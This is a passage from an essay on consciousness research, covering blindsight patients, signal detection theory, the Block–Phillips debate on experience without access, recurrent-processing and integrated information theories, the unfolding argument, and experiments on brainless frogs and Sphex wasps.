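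Briscoe and Schwenkler point out that the illusion's effect on grip, 1.6 millimetres, is nearly two thirds of its 2.5-millimetre effect on estimates, although some philosophers have said that the hand isn't fooled at all. The difference may be partly due to how the experimenters measured it. Whitwell and colleagues' discussion of Schenk's experiment implies that people's finger-and-thumb estimates normally increase more steeply with real width than their grips do. If, hypothetically, an estimate grew by 1.25 millimetres and a grip by 0.8 for every extra millimetre of real width, the illusion would have the same effect on both as a real change of 2 millimetres (2.5 ÷ 1.25 = 1.6 ÷ 0.8 = 2). We therefore can't compare the raw figures without knowing the real slopes.

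Hand movements also resist illusions only in some conditions. Illusions affect slow movements, awkward and unpractised grips, and grasps made with one eye closed. Claudia Gonzalez and colleagues found that illusions affected precise grasps with the left hand but not the right, even in left-handed people. This pattern fits Briscoe and Schwenkler's view that people rely on conscious vision when they can't reach quickly and automatically. It could also mean that the ventral stream sends the hand unconscious information in those conditions.

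The philosopher Christopher Mole objects that even a large difference between how the hand responds and what the person judges wouldn't show that unconscious vision guides the hand. An experience might present a disk both as larger than its neighbour and as *that* big, and the second part could guide the fingers correctly. In reply, Wayne Wu defends the idea that people sometimes act on unconscious vision, but he thinks current evidence supports only a minimal amount of it.

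Berit Brogaard (2010), in *Are there unconscious perceptual processes?*, defends the traditional view that vision for action and blindsight are both unconscious. Part of her argument is that information in the later stages of the dorsal stream never reaches working memory, the short-term store that people use in thinking. She is using an access criterion to reach a conclusion about experience. Her argument will persuade people who already think that experience requires access to working memory, but others can accept her account of the brain and still ask whether the later dorsal stream produces experience that the person can't report.

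### Blindsight

DF can see colours, so researchers who want to study vision without any reported seeing usually turn to blindsight. The most studied patient, GY, lost nearly all the primary visual cortex on the left side of his brain because of a traffic accident when he was eight. He says he lost all his vision to the right, and that as a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts.

Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz flashed a black circle in GY's blind field during one of two short intervals and asked him which interval it was in. At two locations he was right on 98% and 97% of trials, but he reported being aware of the circle on only 65% and 62%. So on about a third of trials he was right without reporting any awareness. In other experiments, he was almost always right about which way something was moving.

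Another patient, TN, has damage to the primary visual cortex on both sides. Beatrice de Gelder and colleagues reported in 2008 that he walked down a corridor unaided and found his way round obstacles. This looks much more like everyday vision than guessing between two intervals does, and nobody had to prompt him at each obstacle. But we can't tell from his successful walk whether he had a faint experience of the obstacles.

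### A cautious observer

Ian Phillips argues in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* that blindsight patients' vision is conscious but so poor and strange that they are reluctant to call it seeing. His argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a stimulus from how much evidence they need before they say "yes".

Suppose the strength of GY's visual response averages 0 for a blank screen and 2 for a faint light, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. The distance between the two averages, 2, is his sensitivity, which psychologists write as *d′*. GY says "yes" only when the response exceeds a threshold, called his response criterion. With a threshold of 1, halfway between the averages, he would say "yes" to 84% of the lights and 16% of the blank screens.

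Psychologists measure the criterion, *c*, from this halfway point. *Consciousness and Criterion* (Phillips, 2016) reports that Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion averaged 1.87 when he answered yes or no. In our example, this puts his threshold at 2.87, so he would say "yes" to only 19% of the lights and 0.2% of the blank screens. If GY instead has to choose which of two intervals contained the light, he can pick the one with the stronger response, which requires no threshold. With the same signal, he would then be right 92% of the time.

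GY's caution doesn't tell us whether he experiences the lights he fails to report. Phillips imagines paying someone a dollar whenever she correctly says that a stimulus is there and fining her 100 dollars whenever she says so wrongly. She will start to deny seeing things, but few people would think the fine had changed her experience. GY's caution might likewise affect only his answers. Or the weaker signals might produce no experience, in which case most of his denials are correct.

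Phillips supports the first possibility with evidence that patients' reports change with the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth asked GY to press a button when he saw something, and he almost never pressed it for lights in his blind field. But he pressed it for lights across large parts of that field when they asked him to press it when he was aware of something. Another patient, GR, reported no awareness when she had to answer yes or no. When researchers instead gave her a four-point scale that included "weak experience", she seemed to perform better than chance only with some vague experience.

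These experiences may have very little content. GY compared one to "a black shadow moving on a black background". He could tell a red patch from a green one almost perfectly, but not if the experimenters uncovered the patch slowly or if it appeared while his eyes were closed. Iona Alexander and Cowey concluded that he was detecting events that stood out more or less strongly, rather than colours. On Phillips's account, GY experiences something standing out, with no colour or shape, so it isn't surprising that he hesitates to say he sees it.

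Phillips uses GY's strict criterion to offer another explanation for the result of a test like the one Dretske's view favours, in which people have to use what they see to avoid a response. Navindra Persaud and Cowey showed GY a striped patch in the upper or lower part of his blind field and asked him to name the place where it had *not* appeared. At high contrast, he wrongly named the place where it had appeared on 62% of trials, about as often as he named that place when asked to (64%). Persaud and Cowey inferred that the information was unconscious, since he couldn't use it to follow the instruction. Phillips suggests that GY may have named the place that stood out unless he was sure he had seen the patch, and that his strict criterion meant he was seldom sure.

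Caution about saying yes doesn't explain all of GY's results. He was equally sensitive to moving stimuli in the yes-or-no test and when choosing between intervals. But he was more sensitive to stationary striped patterns when choosing between intervals, even after Azzopardi and Cowey corrected for his criterion. They later suggested that his criterion might vary from trial to trial. If it varied as much as the signal in our example, a true sensitivity of 2 would look like about 1.4 in the yes-or-no test, because the two sources of variation add up. Such variation could produce the difference, but it doesn't explain why GY's criterion would be unstable only for stationary stimuli.

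### Replies to Phillips

Michel and Lau, in *Is Blindsight Possible Under Signal Detection Theory?*, think Phillips underestimates the gap between what GY can do and what he reports. In one experiment, researchers weakened the stimuli in his good field until he could tell them apart only as well as those in his blind field. He still reported awareness on 43% of trials in the good field and 3% in the blind field. He was just as willing to bet money on his answers in the blind field, so he wasn't more cautious there overall. But his high bets there were less reliable at predicting which answers were right.

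Phillips replies that equal performance doesn't imply equal experience. A colour-blind driver can tell that a traffic light means stop by which lamp is lit, while another driver can tell by its colour. If GY's experiences in his two fields differ as much as theirs, he might well use the word "aware" differently for each. Michel and Lau answer that even within the blind field, his reports change more than his performance when experimenters alter the contrast or speed of a stimulus. They find it ad hoc to suppose that he has a strange, unacknowledged experience exactly when he denies having one.

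*How (not) to underestimate unconscious perception* also distinguishes being aware of something from being aware of the feature that the task is about, and calls the failure to do so the "criterion content fallacy". For example, feeling that something happened doesn't give a patient a reason to say that it moved left rather than right. This is a good objection to some of Phillips's evidence, but not to GY's report that he could tell red from green because red gave him a stronger feeling, since a difference in strength is enough to choose between two colours. It is much harder to see how he could use strength alone to judge which way something moved.

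Michel and Lau suggest that there may be a perceptual criterion as well as a response criterion. Neurons that respond to elephants sometimes fire when there is no elephant, but we don't constantly have faint experiences of elephants. Some sensory signals may therefore be too weak to produce any experience, however willing we are to report one. If GY's brain damage weakened his signals without lowering his perceptual criterion, his denials of seeing could be accurate. Signal detection theory can't distinguish this account from Phillips's, because both predict the same yes-or-no answers.

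Block has suggested that some patients with another attention disorder might experience things on one side of space without knowing it, so he can't defend unconscious vision just by trusting what patients say. In his exchange with Phillips, he grants that brain damage makes patients' answers hard to interpret, and prefers evidence from healthy people. For example, a rapidly changing pattern of coloured patches shown to one eye can hide, for many seconds, a picture shown to the other. When this works properly, people forced to choose which picture it was do no better than chance. A cautious criterion for saying they saw something can't explain that, because a forced choice doesn't depend on such a criterion.

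In an experiment by Yi Jiang and colleagues that Block cites, the hidden picture had a nude on one side and scrambled fragments on the other. People then judged the tilt of a small striped patch, which they do better where they are already paying attention. The results suggested that hidden male nudes usually drove heterosexual men's attention away from that side, while heterosexual women and gay men showed a neutral or positive response. Block argues that an effect that depends on someone's sexual preferences must be perception by the whole person. Phillips replies that people's pupils also respond to erotic pictures according to their preferences, which he considers an automatic response.

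Phillips sees a dilemma in all such cases. To be sure that a state is unconscious, researchers must show that the person can do almost nothing with it, but then they have little reason to say that the person perceives anything. This argument may be a good defence of the claim that all perception is conscious, but it matters less to the question of whether sensory information can guide a response without experience. In his exchange with Block, Phillips accepts that an undetectable coloured shape can speed up people's responses to a matching colour by about 25 milliseconds. He also accepts that this is arguably good evidence of an unconscious representation in the visual system, and denies only that the representation belongs to the person.

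### Work since 2025

Recent studies of patients support one of Phillips's claims, that complete absence of awareness is unusual. Kronemer, Gobo and colleagues (2025), in *Eye metrics often reflect visual conscious awareness, conscious content, and neural processing*, tested eight people who were blind in part of their visual field because of brain damage. All eight reported experiencing something in the blind area at least occasionally, and four did so on more than a tenth of trials. One compared it to static on an old television, and another said there was a fog over that side. The researchers also recorded pupil size, blinks and tiny eye movements, and found responses in all four patients who often reported awareness and in one of the four who seldom did.

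That last patient might have had unreported experiences, or eye responses without experience. We can't tell which from the eye measures, since researchers treat them as signs of awareness partly because they usually agree with people's reports. *Generalisation of training-induced recovery in occipital stroke* likewise found a strong correlation between how well stroke patients performed and how often they reported awareness, even before training. It suggests that the classical definition of blindsight may not fit most of its participants. A few patients could still be like GY, and the others could still have lacked awareness on individual trials.

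Amerio, Michel and colleagues, in *Unconscious Perception of Vernier Offsets*, note that most studies reporting that people can discriminate unseen things don't control for a biased criterion. One way round this is to measure reaction times instead of asking people what they saw. But *Blindsight and residual vision* (2026) found that the current versions of one such test are too insensitive and unreliable to be much use. They missed several patients who showed blindsight on other tests.

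### From a pathway to a whole animal

If Milner and Goodale are right that DF's dorsal stream shapes her grip without any experience of width, then accurate guidance isn't enough for experience, at least within a human brain. This weakens any argument that a missile must see its target because it tracks it so well. It doesn't show that the missile, or an animal with only a simple visual pathway, feels nothing.

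The same pathway can have a different role in a different brain. In a healthy person, information from the dorsal stream may stay unconscious because experience depends on other parts of the brain. An animal without those other parts might have no experience, or its experience might depend on the pathway it does have. We can't tell which from DF's case, because she still has all of her brain outside the damaged areas.

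The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey worked with a monkey called Helen, who had lost her primary visual cortex in an operation. *Phenomenal consciousness* describes how he first sat with her and offered her treats, and within hours she was reaching for pieces of apple. Seven years later, she could run around an arena, avoid obstacles and pick up peanuts. Helen still had an older route from the eye to the midbrain, which mammals share with frogs. If she saw nothing consciously, this route can guide a monkey without visual experience. But a frog's brain evolved to work with that route, while Helen's had lost a large part of the system it normally used, so her case does not show that frogs, or bees, are naturally blindsighted.

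We also can't ask Helen what she experienced. *Early postlesional visuomotor capacity after V1 damage in the macaque* describes this as a central problem for research on blindsight in monkeys. They can't say that they didn't see something they responded to, so researchers have to infer blindness from behaviour. *Acute requirement for the hippocampus in putatively conscious vision* reports an experiment on 16 mice without a primary visual cortex. By one measure of how well a target guided their choices, 14 were blind, and 8 of those 14 did significantly better on a second measure. This resembles the gap between GY's two kinds of test. But a mouse that doesn't run towards a target may have experienced nothing, or something too faint to be worth running for.

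## Whether there can be experience without access

A wired system that fails a strict access criterion might still feel something, unless experience requires access. The most direct counterexample to that requirement would be a person who experiences something she has no access to, but she couldn't tell anyone about it.

One possible case of experience without access is a patient known as GK, whom Block discusses in his 2007 article. GK can identify a single object on either side, but when there is an object on each side, he identifies the one on the right and says he doesn't see the other. The neuroscientist Geraint Rees scanned GK's brain while showing him a face on the left. When GK denied seeing it, the brain area that responds to faces was almost as active as when he reported seeing a face. Perhaps he experienced the face without knowing it, or perhaps experiencing a face takes something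 more, which was missing from his brain at the time. His report can't settle which is right, because he would deny seeing the face either way.

Block explains in *Consciousness, Big Science, and Conceptual Clarity* why more detailed brain scans wouldn't settle the matter. Researchers usually look for the basis of experience by comparing brain activity when people say they saw something with brain activity when they say they didn't. But people who say they saw it also have access to it, so the comparison doesn't separate the basis of experience from the basis of access. To decide about GK, we would first have to know whether the machinery of access is part of the basis of experience, which is what we wanted to find out. Block called this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research in a 2007 article. It applies equally to a sealed module in a healthy brain.

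Access might be part of experience, or it might only help to produce it, as light helps a banana grow without being an ingredient of it. If access only helps to produce experience, experience might arise in some other way in a system that has no access at all. This uncertainty makes it hard to draw conclusions about experience without access from the experiences we can access. Chemists can study the water within reach and draw conclusions about water in distant galaxies because nobody thinks that water is partly made of our access to it.

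### Sperling's letters and Landman's rectangles

Block thinks we can get around the puzzle by looking for the theory that best explains all the evidence, and his main evidence comes from healthy people. In 1960 the psychologist George Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They said they could see all or almost all of the letters, but they could name only about four. Sperling then played a high, medium or low tone just after the letters disappeared to indicate whether they should name the top, middle or bottom row. They could now name nearly all the letters in that row. Since they could name three letters from any row without knowing in advance which row it would be, they must still have had information about roughly nine letters when the tone sounded.

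Rogier Landman and colleagues (2003) found a similar effect that lasts longer. They showed people a circle of eight rectangles for half a second, then a blank screen, then another circle of rectangles. A line pointed to one rectangle, and people had to say whether its orientation had changed. When the line appeared with the second circle, people did as well as if they had kept track of four rectangles and guessed about the rest, which would make them right 75% of the time. When it appeared with the first circle, they kept track of almost all eight. When it appeared during the blank screen, up to a second and a half after the first circle had gone, they still kept track of between six and seven.

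Working memory seems to hold only about four such items. Block therefore concludes that experience "overflows" access, meaning that people experience the particular shapes of all or almost all the rectangles, as they say they do, but can bring only about four into the workspace.

Block then argues that this conclusion fits what we know about the brain, a fit he calls a "mesh" between psychology and neuroscience. Areas at the front of the brain limit how much working memory can hold, while visual experience seems to depend mainly on areas at the back. Sid Kouider and colleagues showed people a word clearly enough for them to notice it while they were busy with another word. They could hardly identify the first word, which strongly activated visual areas but didn't trigger the usual activity at the front. If such activity in visual areas is enough for experience, it can explain why people experience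 more than working memory holds.

The explanation is needed only if experience really does hold more. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues, who defend global workspace theory, think that people mistake what they could see for what they do see, like someone who thinks the refrigerator light is always on. People can be wrong about what they see. In one experiment, a computer tracked readers' eyes and showed normal text only around the point where they were looking, from a few letters to the left to 15 letters to the right. The rest of the page was garbled, but readers thought the whole page was normal.

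Block replies that people say they see the whole display even when nobody asks them to name any letters. He also cites Geoffrey Loftus and colleagues, who used a grid of 25 squares with dots in 24 of them. They showed half the dots, paused, then showed the other half. People could find the empty square in almost exactly the conditions in which the two halves looked to them like one complete grid. This is good evidence that people don't describe such displays carelessly, but weaker evidence for overflow, because people who find the empty square are using what they see.

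### A reply that works in both directions

Phillips (2018), in *The methodological puzzle of phenomenal consciousness*, offers a general way to resist such arguments. We can accept that the brain briefly stores a lot of information about the display, but deny that people experience all of it. Perhaps most of Sperling's letters were stored unconsciously, and the tone selected which ones became conscious.

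Phillips is equally critical of evidence on the other side. In an experiment by Zohar Bronfman and colleagues, people concentrated on one row of coloured letters but could also judge how varied the colours in the other rows were. Emily Ward and colleagues then shuffled the colours in those other rows on half the trials. People did not notice the shuffling at all, although they judged the variety of colours as well as before. Ward and her colleagues took this to favour the view that people experience a general colourfulness rather than each letter's colour. But to notice the shuffling, people would have had to remember the individual colours long enough to compare them. If those colours never reached working memory, people would miss the change whether or not they had experienced them.

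People could also see a lot and have access to all of it. Phillips mentions the philosopher Peter Carruthers's suggestion that the brain can broadcast much more information while the senses are still supplying it than it can keep in working memory afterwards. If so, people could both experience and have access to all the letters while they were on the screen.

Even if Block is right about overflow, that only partly supports the possibility of experience in a wired system. Any of Sperling's letters could have reached working memory if the tone had cued its row. Block later wrote that his view allows experience without actual access, not experience "without any possibility of cognitive access". A wired controller lacks that possibility, because nothing in it could use the signal for any other purpose.

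In 2007 Block argued that if actual access isn't part of experience, it is hard to see why potential access should be. Ward, Roberts and Clark have an answer, because they think experience partly consists in being ready to use what we see. Block does have a good argument that potential access isn't sufficient for experience. Plenty of information that everyone agrees is unconscious would also become available if we attended to it. But this leaves open whether potential access is necessary, which is the question that matters for a wired system.

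### Lamme's local loops

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme argues that experience doesn't require access. When you look at something, signals first sweep forward through the visual areas of your brain. Lamme thinks this feedforward sweep is unconscious. Later areas then send signals back to earlier ones, which he calls recurrent processing. These loops stay within the visual areas at first, then extend to the frontal and parietal areas that support reasoning and report. According to Lamme, the local loops are enough for experience, and the wider ones add access.

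Some of his evidence comes from masking. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* describes how a second image, shown perhaps 40 milliseconds after the first, can stop people from seeing the first. Signals from the first image still sweep forward, but the sweep from the second suppresses the first image's recurrent processing.

Researchers have also interrupted the loops directly. A magnetic pulse to V5, a visual area that responds to motion, can make people see moving flashes of light. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh followed this pulse with another to V1, the primary visual cortex, about 50 milliseconds later, when signals from V5 would be arriving there. People then said the flashes were mostly stationary. This is good evidence that feedback from V5 to V1 matters for seeing motion. But everyone in the experiment could report what they saw, so it doesn't show that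 they would have had any experience if the loops had stayed within the visual areas.

*Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* makes a similar objection to the whole theory. If neither reports nor performance can show that experience is absent, the only evidence for experience is the recurrent processing itself. According to Block, Lamme proposes to define consciousness as recurrent processing because he thinks this is the only way to study it scientifically, not because he claims the definition is correct. That may be a sensible research policy, but a definition adopted for this reason can't show that a system feels something.

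As *A Deeper Look* states the theory, any system is phenomenally conscious if its later stages of processing feed information back to earlier ones. The robot with crossed wires has no such feedback, because its only feedback loop runs through the room. But an engineer could add some with a few more wires, and the theory would then count the robot as conscious even though it would still only steer towards the lamp. Lamme's defenders could say that the loops must also organise what the system perceives, for example by separating a figure from its background. That would exclude the modified robot, but perhaps not a robot with a good camera and the same wired response.

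DF could fit her grip to a block without being able to judge its width. According to the theory, she may still have experienced the width if the circuits that control her grip contain the right kind of loop. *Split-Brain* reports that the theory allows for "islands" of conscious information to which people aren't attending, and DF's experience of the width would be one of them.

### Experiments without report

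If reports cause the trouble, researchers could study experience without them. When each of your eyes is shown a different picture, you usually see one picture for a few seconds, then the other. Stefan Frässle and colleagues found that they could follow these changes from people's eye movements and pupil size, so they could compare brain activity when people reported each change with activity when they just watched. Put simply, frontal areas showed extra activity during the changes only when people reported them.

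This seems to show that the frontal areas support report but not experience. Phillips gives two reasons for doubt. First, the researchers wanted to know what causes the changes, so they subtracted the activity they recorded when the pictures really alternated on the screen. If a frontal area always contributes three units of activity when someone starts to experience a new picture, it will contribute three units in both conditions and the subtraction will give zero, even if the experience depends on that activity. Second, a frontal area might need to be active all the time for us to experience anything, without its activity changing when the picture does.

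People who don't press a button to report what they see may still notice it and think about it, so experiments that remove the report don't necessarily remove access.

Block discusses an experiment proposed by Christof Koch and Naotsugu Tsuchiya, which would use light to block the feedback from frontal to sensory areas in genetically altered mice. The mice would make a visual choice and then, in effect, bet food on whether it was right. A confident bet would suggest that the mouse had consciously seen the target. But Block points out that without this feedback a mouse might have such chaotic experiences that it wouldn't trust any of them. A mouse with no visual experience might also bet confidently, since the blindsight patient TN seemed confident walking down a corridor.

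The philosopher Nicholas Shea has suggested collecting many possible signs of consciousness and checking which tend to occur together, as doctors might group symptoms before they understand a disease. If the signs formed two clusters, one might indicate experience and the other access. Phillips answers that a global workspace theorist could instead take the first cluster to indicate information that is ready to become conscious, and the second to indicate information that people both experience and have access to.

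In 2012 Block bet that researchers would settle within ten years whether experience requires access. Phillips concluded in 2018 that we don't know the answer and "do not know how to find out", though he doesn't say we never could. His caution seems right about the experiments so far, and it should make us wary of confidently claiming or denying that wired systems have experience.

### One consciousness with two conditions

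In *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025) argue that there is only one kind of consciousness and that it has two necessary conditions. The information must have the right structure to feel like something, which makes it "potentially phenomenal", and the system must have access to it. If either condition is missing, the processing is unconscious.

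On this view, people can't experience a letter they have no access to, but they may experience letters they can't report, because memory and language limit report more than they limit access. Theories that seemed to be rivals might also describe different conditions for experience. Lamme's loops could give information the right structure, and the global workspace could provide access to it.

Mudrik and colleagues appeal to experiments in which people don't report what they see. These experiments usually find much less activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, but most still link some parts of it to what people see. Mudrik and colleagues think this counts against the claim that processing in sensory areas is sufficient for experience. The evidence is suggestive, but the remaining prefrontal activity could come from people thinking about what they see.

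The proposal avoids the odd idea of an experience that nobody is aware of having. But suppose that GK's brain represented the face with the right structure and he had no access to that representation. Block could still ask whether it felt like something to GK, and calling the information only "potentially" phenomenal assumes that it didn't. Mudrik and colleagues say they aren't just changing the vocabulary, so they need evidence that such states don't feel like anything. The methodological puzzle makes that evidence hard to get.

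Their access condition is also much weaker than Block's, requiring only that the information connect with other systems in a way that allows "at least a minimal influence on cognition/behavior". That is close to loose access, so the crossed-wire robot's light reading seems to pass. If the robot isn't conscious, it must be because a single brightness value lacks the structure needed for experience. A controller that built up a detailed visual scene and used it only to steer might meet both conditions.

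DF's case makes it hard to keep the condition this weak. The width of the block had more than a minimal influence on her hand. If she didn't experience the width, either the information had the wrong structure or access requires more than influence. Mudrik and colleagues could require the information to reach systems that use it flexibly, in which case every wired controller would fail the condition. But they don't specify which systems have to receive it, and they list the right structure for experience among the open questions.

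### Two controllers with the same behaviour

Some theories specify the structure, and they can imply different answers for two machines that behave identically. Suppose a robot is driving towards a flickering lamp, and its controller has to smooth its light-sensor readings before setting the speed.

One controller uses a loop. Unit A averages each new reading with the number in unit B, sends the result to the motors, and copies it to B for next time. If B starts at 0 and the readings are 8, 4 and 6, the outputs are 4, 4 and 5. The other controller is feedforward. It passes the readings along a row of stores and outputs the sum of half the newest reading, a quarter of the one before and an eighth of the one before that. For the same readings, its outputs are also 4, 4 and 5 (the last is 3 + 1 + 1). With enough stores, it will match the loop over a run of any fixed length.

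Both controllers are wired, since the readings alone fix the speed. No behavioural test of access can separate them, because they will drive at the same speed as each other under any lights we show them. Making them cleverer wouldn't solve this problem. *The Unfolding Argument* (Doerig, Schurger and colleagues, 2019) describes a feedforward version of a global workspace, in which each layer copies the contents to the next and other systems can read them at any stage. This version could pass the same tests as a workspace with loops.

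Integrated information theory, developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi, does separate the two controllers. It starts from features that every experience is supposed to have, such as being a unified whole, and works out what a physical system must be like to have them. The quantity φ measures how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Researchers calculate it by finding the way of cutting the system in two that disrupts it least, adjusting for the number of connections each cut breaks. In the row of stores, later stores never affect earlier ones, so a cut in that direction changes nothing and φ is zero. In the loop, A and B affect each other, so φ can be greater than zero.

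*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) calculated φ for a more complicated pair: a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feedforward chain. Their outputs depended on their inputs in exactly the same way after a set delay, but the network had a φ of 0.28 bits and the chain had zero. No number of tests of input and output at that delay could tell them apart, but recording one internal unit gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials. Researchers can therefore find out which machine has the loops, but this doesn't establish whether the loops make it feel anything.

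The theory's answers are nearly the reverse of an access criterion's. It implies that the smoothing controller with the loop has a little experience if its φ is above zero, although it can't plan anything. A feedforward planner would have none, however well it reasoned. Supporters of the theory accept this. *Consciousness* (2014) uses the term "perfect" zombie for a feedforward system that behaves exactly like a human being.

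The feedforward controller needs more stores as the run gets longer, but φ is not just a measure of efficiency. *Integrated Information Theory and Isomorphic Feed-Forward Philosophical Zombies* (2019) constructs a feedforward system with exactly as many states as its recurrent counterpart. The two perform the same computation with the same resources, but only the recurrent one has a φ above zero.

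### The unfolding argument

Doerig and his colleagues use these pairs to argue against Lamme's theory as well as Tononi's. Scientists who study consciousness rely on what people report, or on measurements they have checked against reports. For any recurrent system, there is a feedforward one that would give the same reports. We also can't start by treating some kind of brain activity as a sign of consciousness, because its relation to consciousness is what we are trying to discover. So no experiment can support a theory which implies that only the recurrent system is conscious, and if the theory's defenders allow that the feedforward system might be conscious too, the theory is false.

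They illustrate this with a hypothetical implant that replaces the part of a woman's brain that processes sound. The implant has no loops, but it receives and sends the same signals as the tissue it replaced. She still says that she enjoys the sound of rain, and she still understands what people tell her. Someone who believes that hearing requires loops must conclude that she no longer hears anything, although nothing she says or does supports that.

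Conversely, an engineer could insert a device with a very high φ into a feedforward system, then add a circuit that exactly undoes the device's effect on the signal. With this change, the robot with crossed wires would follow the lamp as before, but integrated information theory would imply that it was now conscious, perhaps highly so.

Usher, Negro and colleagues (2023), in *When philosophical nuance matters*, reply that the argument proves too much. Two machines can also behave identically while processing information differently. One might add 5 to a number and subtract it again before doing what the other does. More seriously, a machine that looked up every response in an enormous table could behave like a person with a global workspace. By the same reasoning, nobody could test global workspace theory either, though Doerig and his colleagues think their argument does not affect it. Doerig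 and his colleagues have answered that the table would count as having a workspace if we define a workspace by its function. Usher and colleagues object that this reduces function to outward behaviour.

Usher and colleagues also deny that evidence from the brain has to be circular. A theory might predict that interrupting a certain loop will change what people experience, and researchers can test this on themselves or on volunteers. We have good reason to trust the volunteers' reports, because their brains are like ours and we know from our own case that such brains produce experience. If a feedforward robot says it hears the rain, we have less reason to believe it. Usher and colleagues therefore recommend testing theories of consciousness on human beings rather than on systems very different from us.

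In *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022) argue that if φ, integrated information theory's measure of consciousness, can change without affecting anything we say, then our reports of our experiences don't depend on those experiences, and we can't trust the reports. But the theory starts from what people report about experience, so it undermines its own starting point.

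That is a serious problem for a theory that identifies experience with φ, but researchers can still learn whether loops matter in human brains. Pascual-Leone and Walsh's experiment with magnetic pulses is some evidence that they do. Extending the result to machines is harder. Loops might matter because of their structure, as Tononi and Lamme think, or because they keep a signal going long enough for the rest of the brain to use it. These explanations are hard to separate in human experiments, because interrupting a loop can also interfere with access. But they have different implications for the controller with units A and B, whose loop only smooths the light from a flickering lamp.

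## Bees, frogs and other simple animals

A frog with no brain will wipe acid off its thigh, and a bee that has found nectar will fly home and direct other bees to it. Neither can tell us whether it feels anything, but we can find out how each uses what it senses. That can show us where hardwired responses end in real animals, though whether experience begins at the same point is a separate question.

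### The frog without a brain

In 1853 the German physiologist Eduard Pflüger described experiments on decapitated frogs. *The Curious Case of the Decapitated Frog* (Klein, 2016) gives the procedure that later textbooks recommended. The experimenter destroys a frog's brain but leaves its spinal cord, hangs it from a hook, and touches its thigh with paper dipped in acetic acid. The frog wipes the acid away with one foot. The experimenter washes the frog, waits five minutes, cuts off that foot and applies the acid again. The frog typically wipes with the other foot, or rubs its thigh against a nearby surface, instead of just waving the stump.

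Pflüger concluded that the spinal cord produces a consciousness of its own. The philosopher Rudolf Lotze replied that the frog's nervous system might have learned these movements while it still had a brain. But few frogs can have practised the movement seen in another experiment. If an experimenter lays a brainless frog on its back, holds one leg straight up and puts acid on that leg, the frog raises its other leg into the same unusual position to wipe it.

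In 1858 a Canadian doctor, Paton, reported in *Experiments in Reference to Section II. of a Paper* that a frog with its whole brain removed passed the toes of its right hind foot over whichever spot he touched on the right side of its back or its right shoulder. According to *Kinematic strategies and sensorimotor transformations in the wiping movements of frogs*, such frogs can wipe almost any place on their body and legs. To do this, the spinal cord has to combine the location of the irritation with the current position of the body.

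This is more varied than most reflexes, but it may still be hard-wired. Suppose the cord follows a rule like "wipe with the nearest foot, and if the burning continues, try another movement". The sensory state, which includes where the acid is, how the legs are lying and how long the burning has lasted, would then still determine what the frog does. The frog varies its movements, but always to remove the acid, and nothing in these experiments suggests that it would put up with the acid to get food.

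The English critic and physiologist George Henry Lewes thought that choosing a means to an end was the mark of sensation and will. He was confident that he could also find any other outward sign people might prefer in a decapitated frog. They would then have to accept that the decapitated frog had sensation, or admit that they had no grounds for attributing it to a healthy one.

Lewes was too confident. If the experimenter cuts the cord below the medulla, the lowest part of the brain, the frog will still wipe off acid with its other foot, but it can't breathe or turn over from its back. We can reasonably ask for more than wiping as evidence of consciousness. It is much harder to show that the cord feels nothing. A person with a severed spinal cord may pull back her foot from a pinprick that she says she can't feel. But her report comes from her brain, which has lost contact with the part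 of the cord that moved the foot. Lewes made a similar cut halfway down a frog's back. When he irritated the front half, the frog crawled away on its front legs and dragged the hind ones. When he irritated the hind legs, they made crawling movements while the front legs lay still. If the hind half felt anything, no information about it would have reached the front half.

Klein argues that experiments couldn't settle the dispute directly, because both sides could accept all the results. He thinks it ended around 1900 because one side's assumptions had led to more productive research. Their productivity is a good reason for physiologists to adopt those assumptions, but it is only indirect evidence about whether a spinal cord feels anything.

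### The wasp at its burrow

The *Sphex* wasp has a reputation for behaviour that looks thoughtful but is mechanical. She paralyses a cricket to feed her young, drags it to the entrance of her burrow, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and goes in alone again. In the usual version of the story, she repeats this every time the experimenter moves the cricket, and one wasp did so forty times. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such mindless routine.

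*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre saw one wasp repeat her routine forty times, but in another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few trials. Cognitive scientists took the story from a 1963 book by an engineer, who left out Fabre's name and a contrary experimental result from his own source. In that experiment, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham moved a wasp's grasshopper several times a day, and on different days she gave up her routine after four to seven repetitions.

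Later counts vary widely. Wasps of one related species repeated the routine up to twenty times, and those of another only three or four. In the most systematic test, Jane Brockmann moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the visit all fifteen times, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five stopped looking for the prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

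The visit to the burrow may also be useful. Some wasps go in to turn round, so they would need to learn a different movement before they could skip the visit. Brockmann thought the wasps repositioned their prey because it can get stuck if they pull it in backwards.

Keijzer's history removes the best-known evidence that insects are automata, but it doesn't show that the wasps understand what they are doing. A wasp would also leave the loop if each repetition weakened her tendency to go inside, which would be an ordinary hard-wired change. The zoologist Walter Teschner made a more suggestive observation. A wasp on a steep slope lost her caterpillar six times as she turned round at the nest. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, held it above the opening and braked it with her legs while she turned. This looks like a new solution, although he saw it in only one wasp on one occasion.

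Insects can also switch strategies without really choosing between them. In *On Being Simple Minded*, Carruthers describes male crickets that wait silently near a singing male and try to intercept the females he attracts. If someone removes the singer, a silent cricket may start to sing. The crickets could be following an evolved rule for when to sing and when to keep quiet. To find out whether an animal acts for a goal, we need a test like outcome devaluation.

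### What devaluation can show

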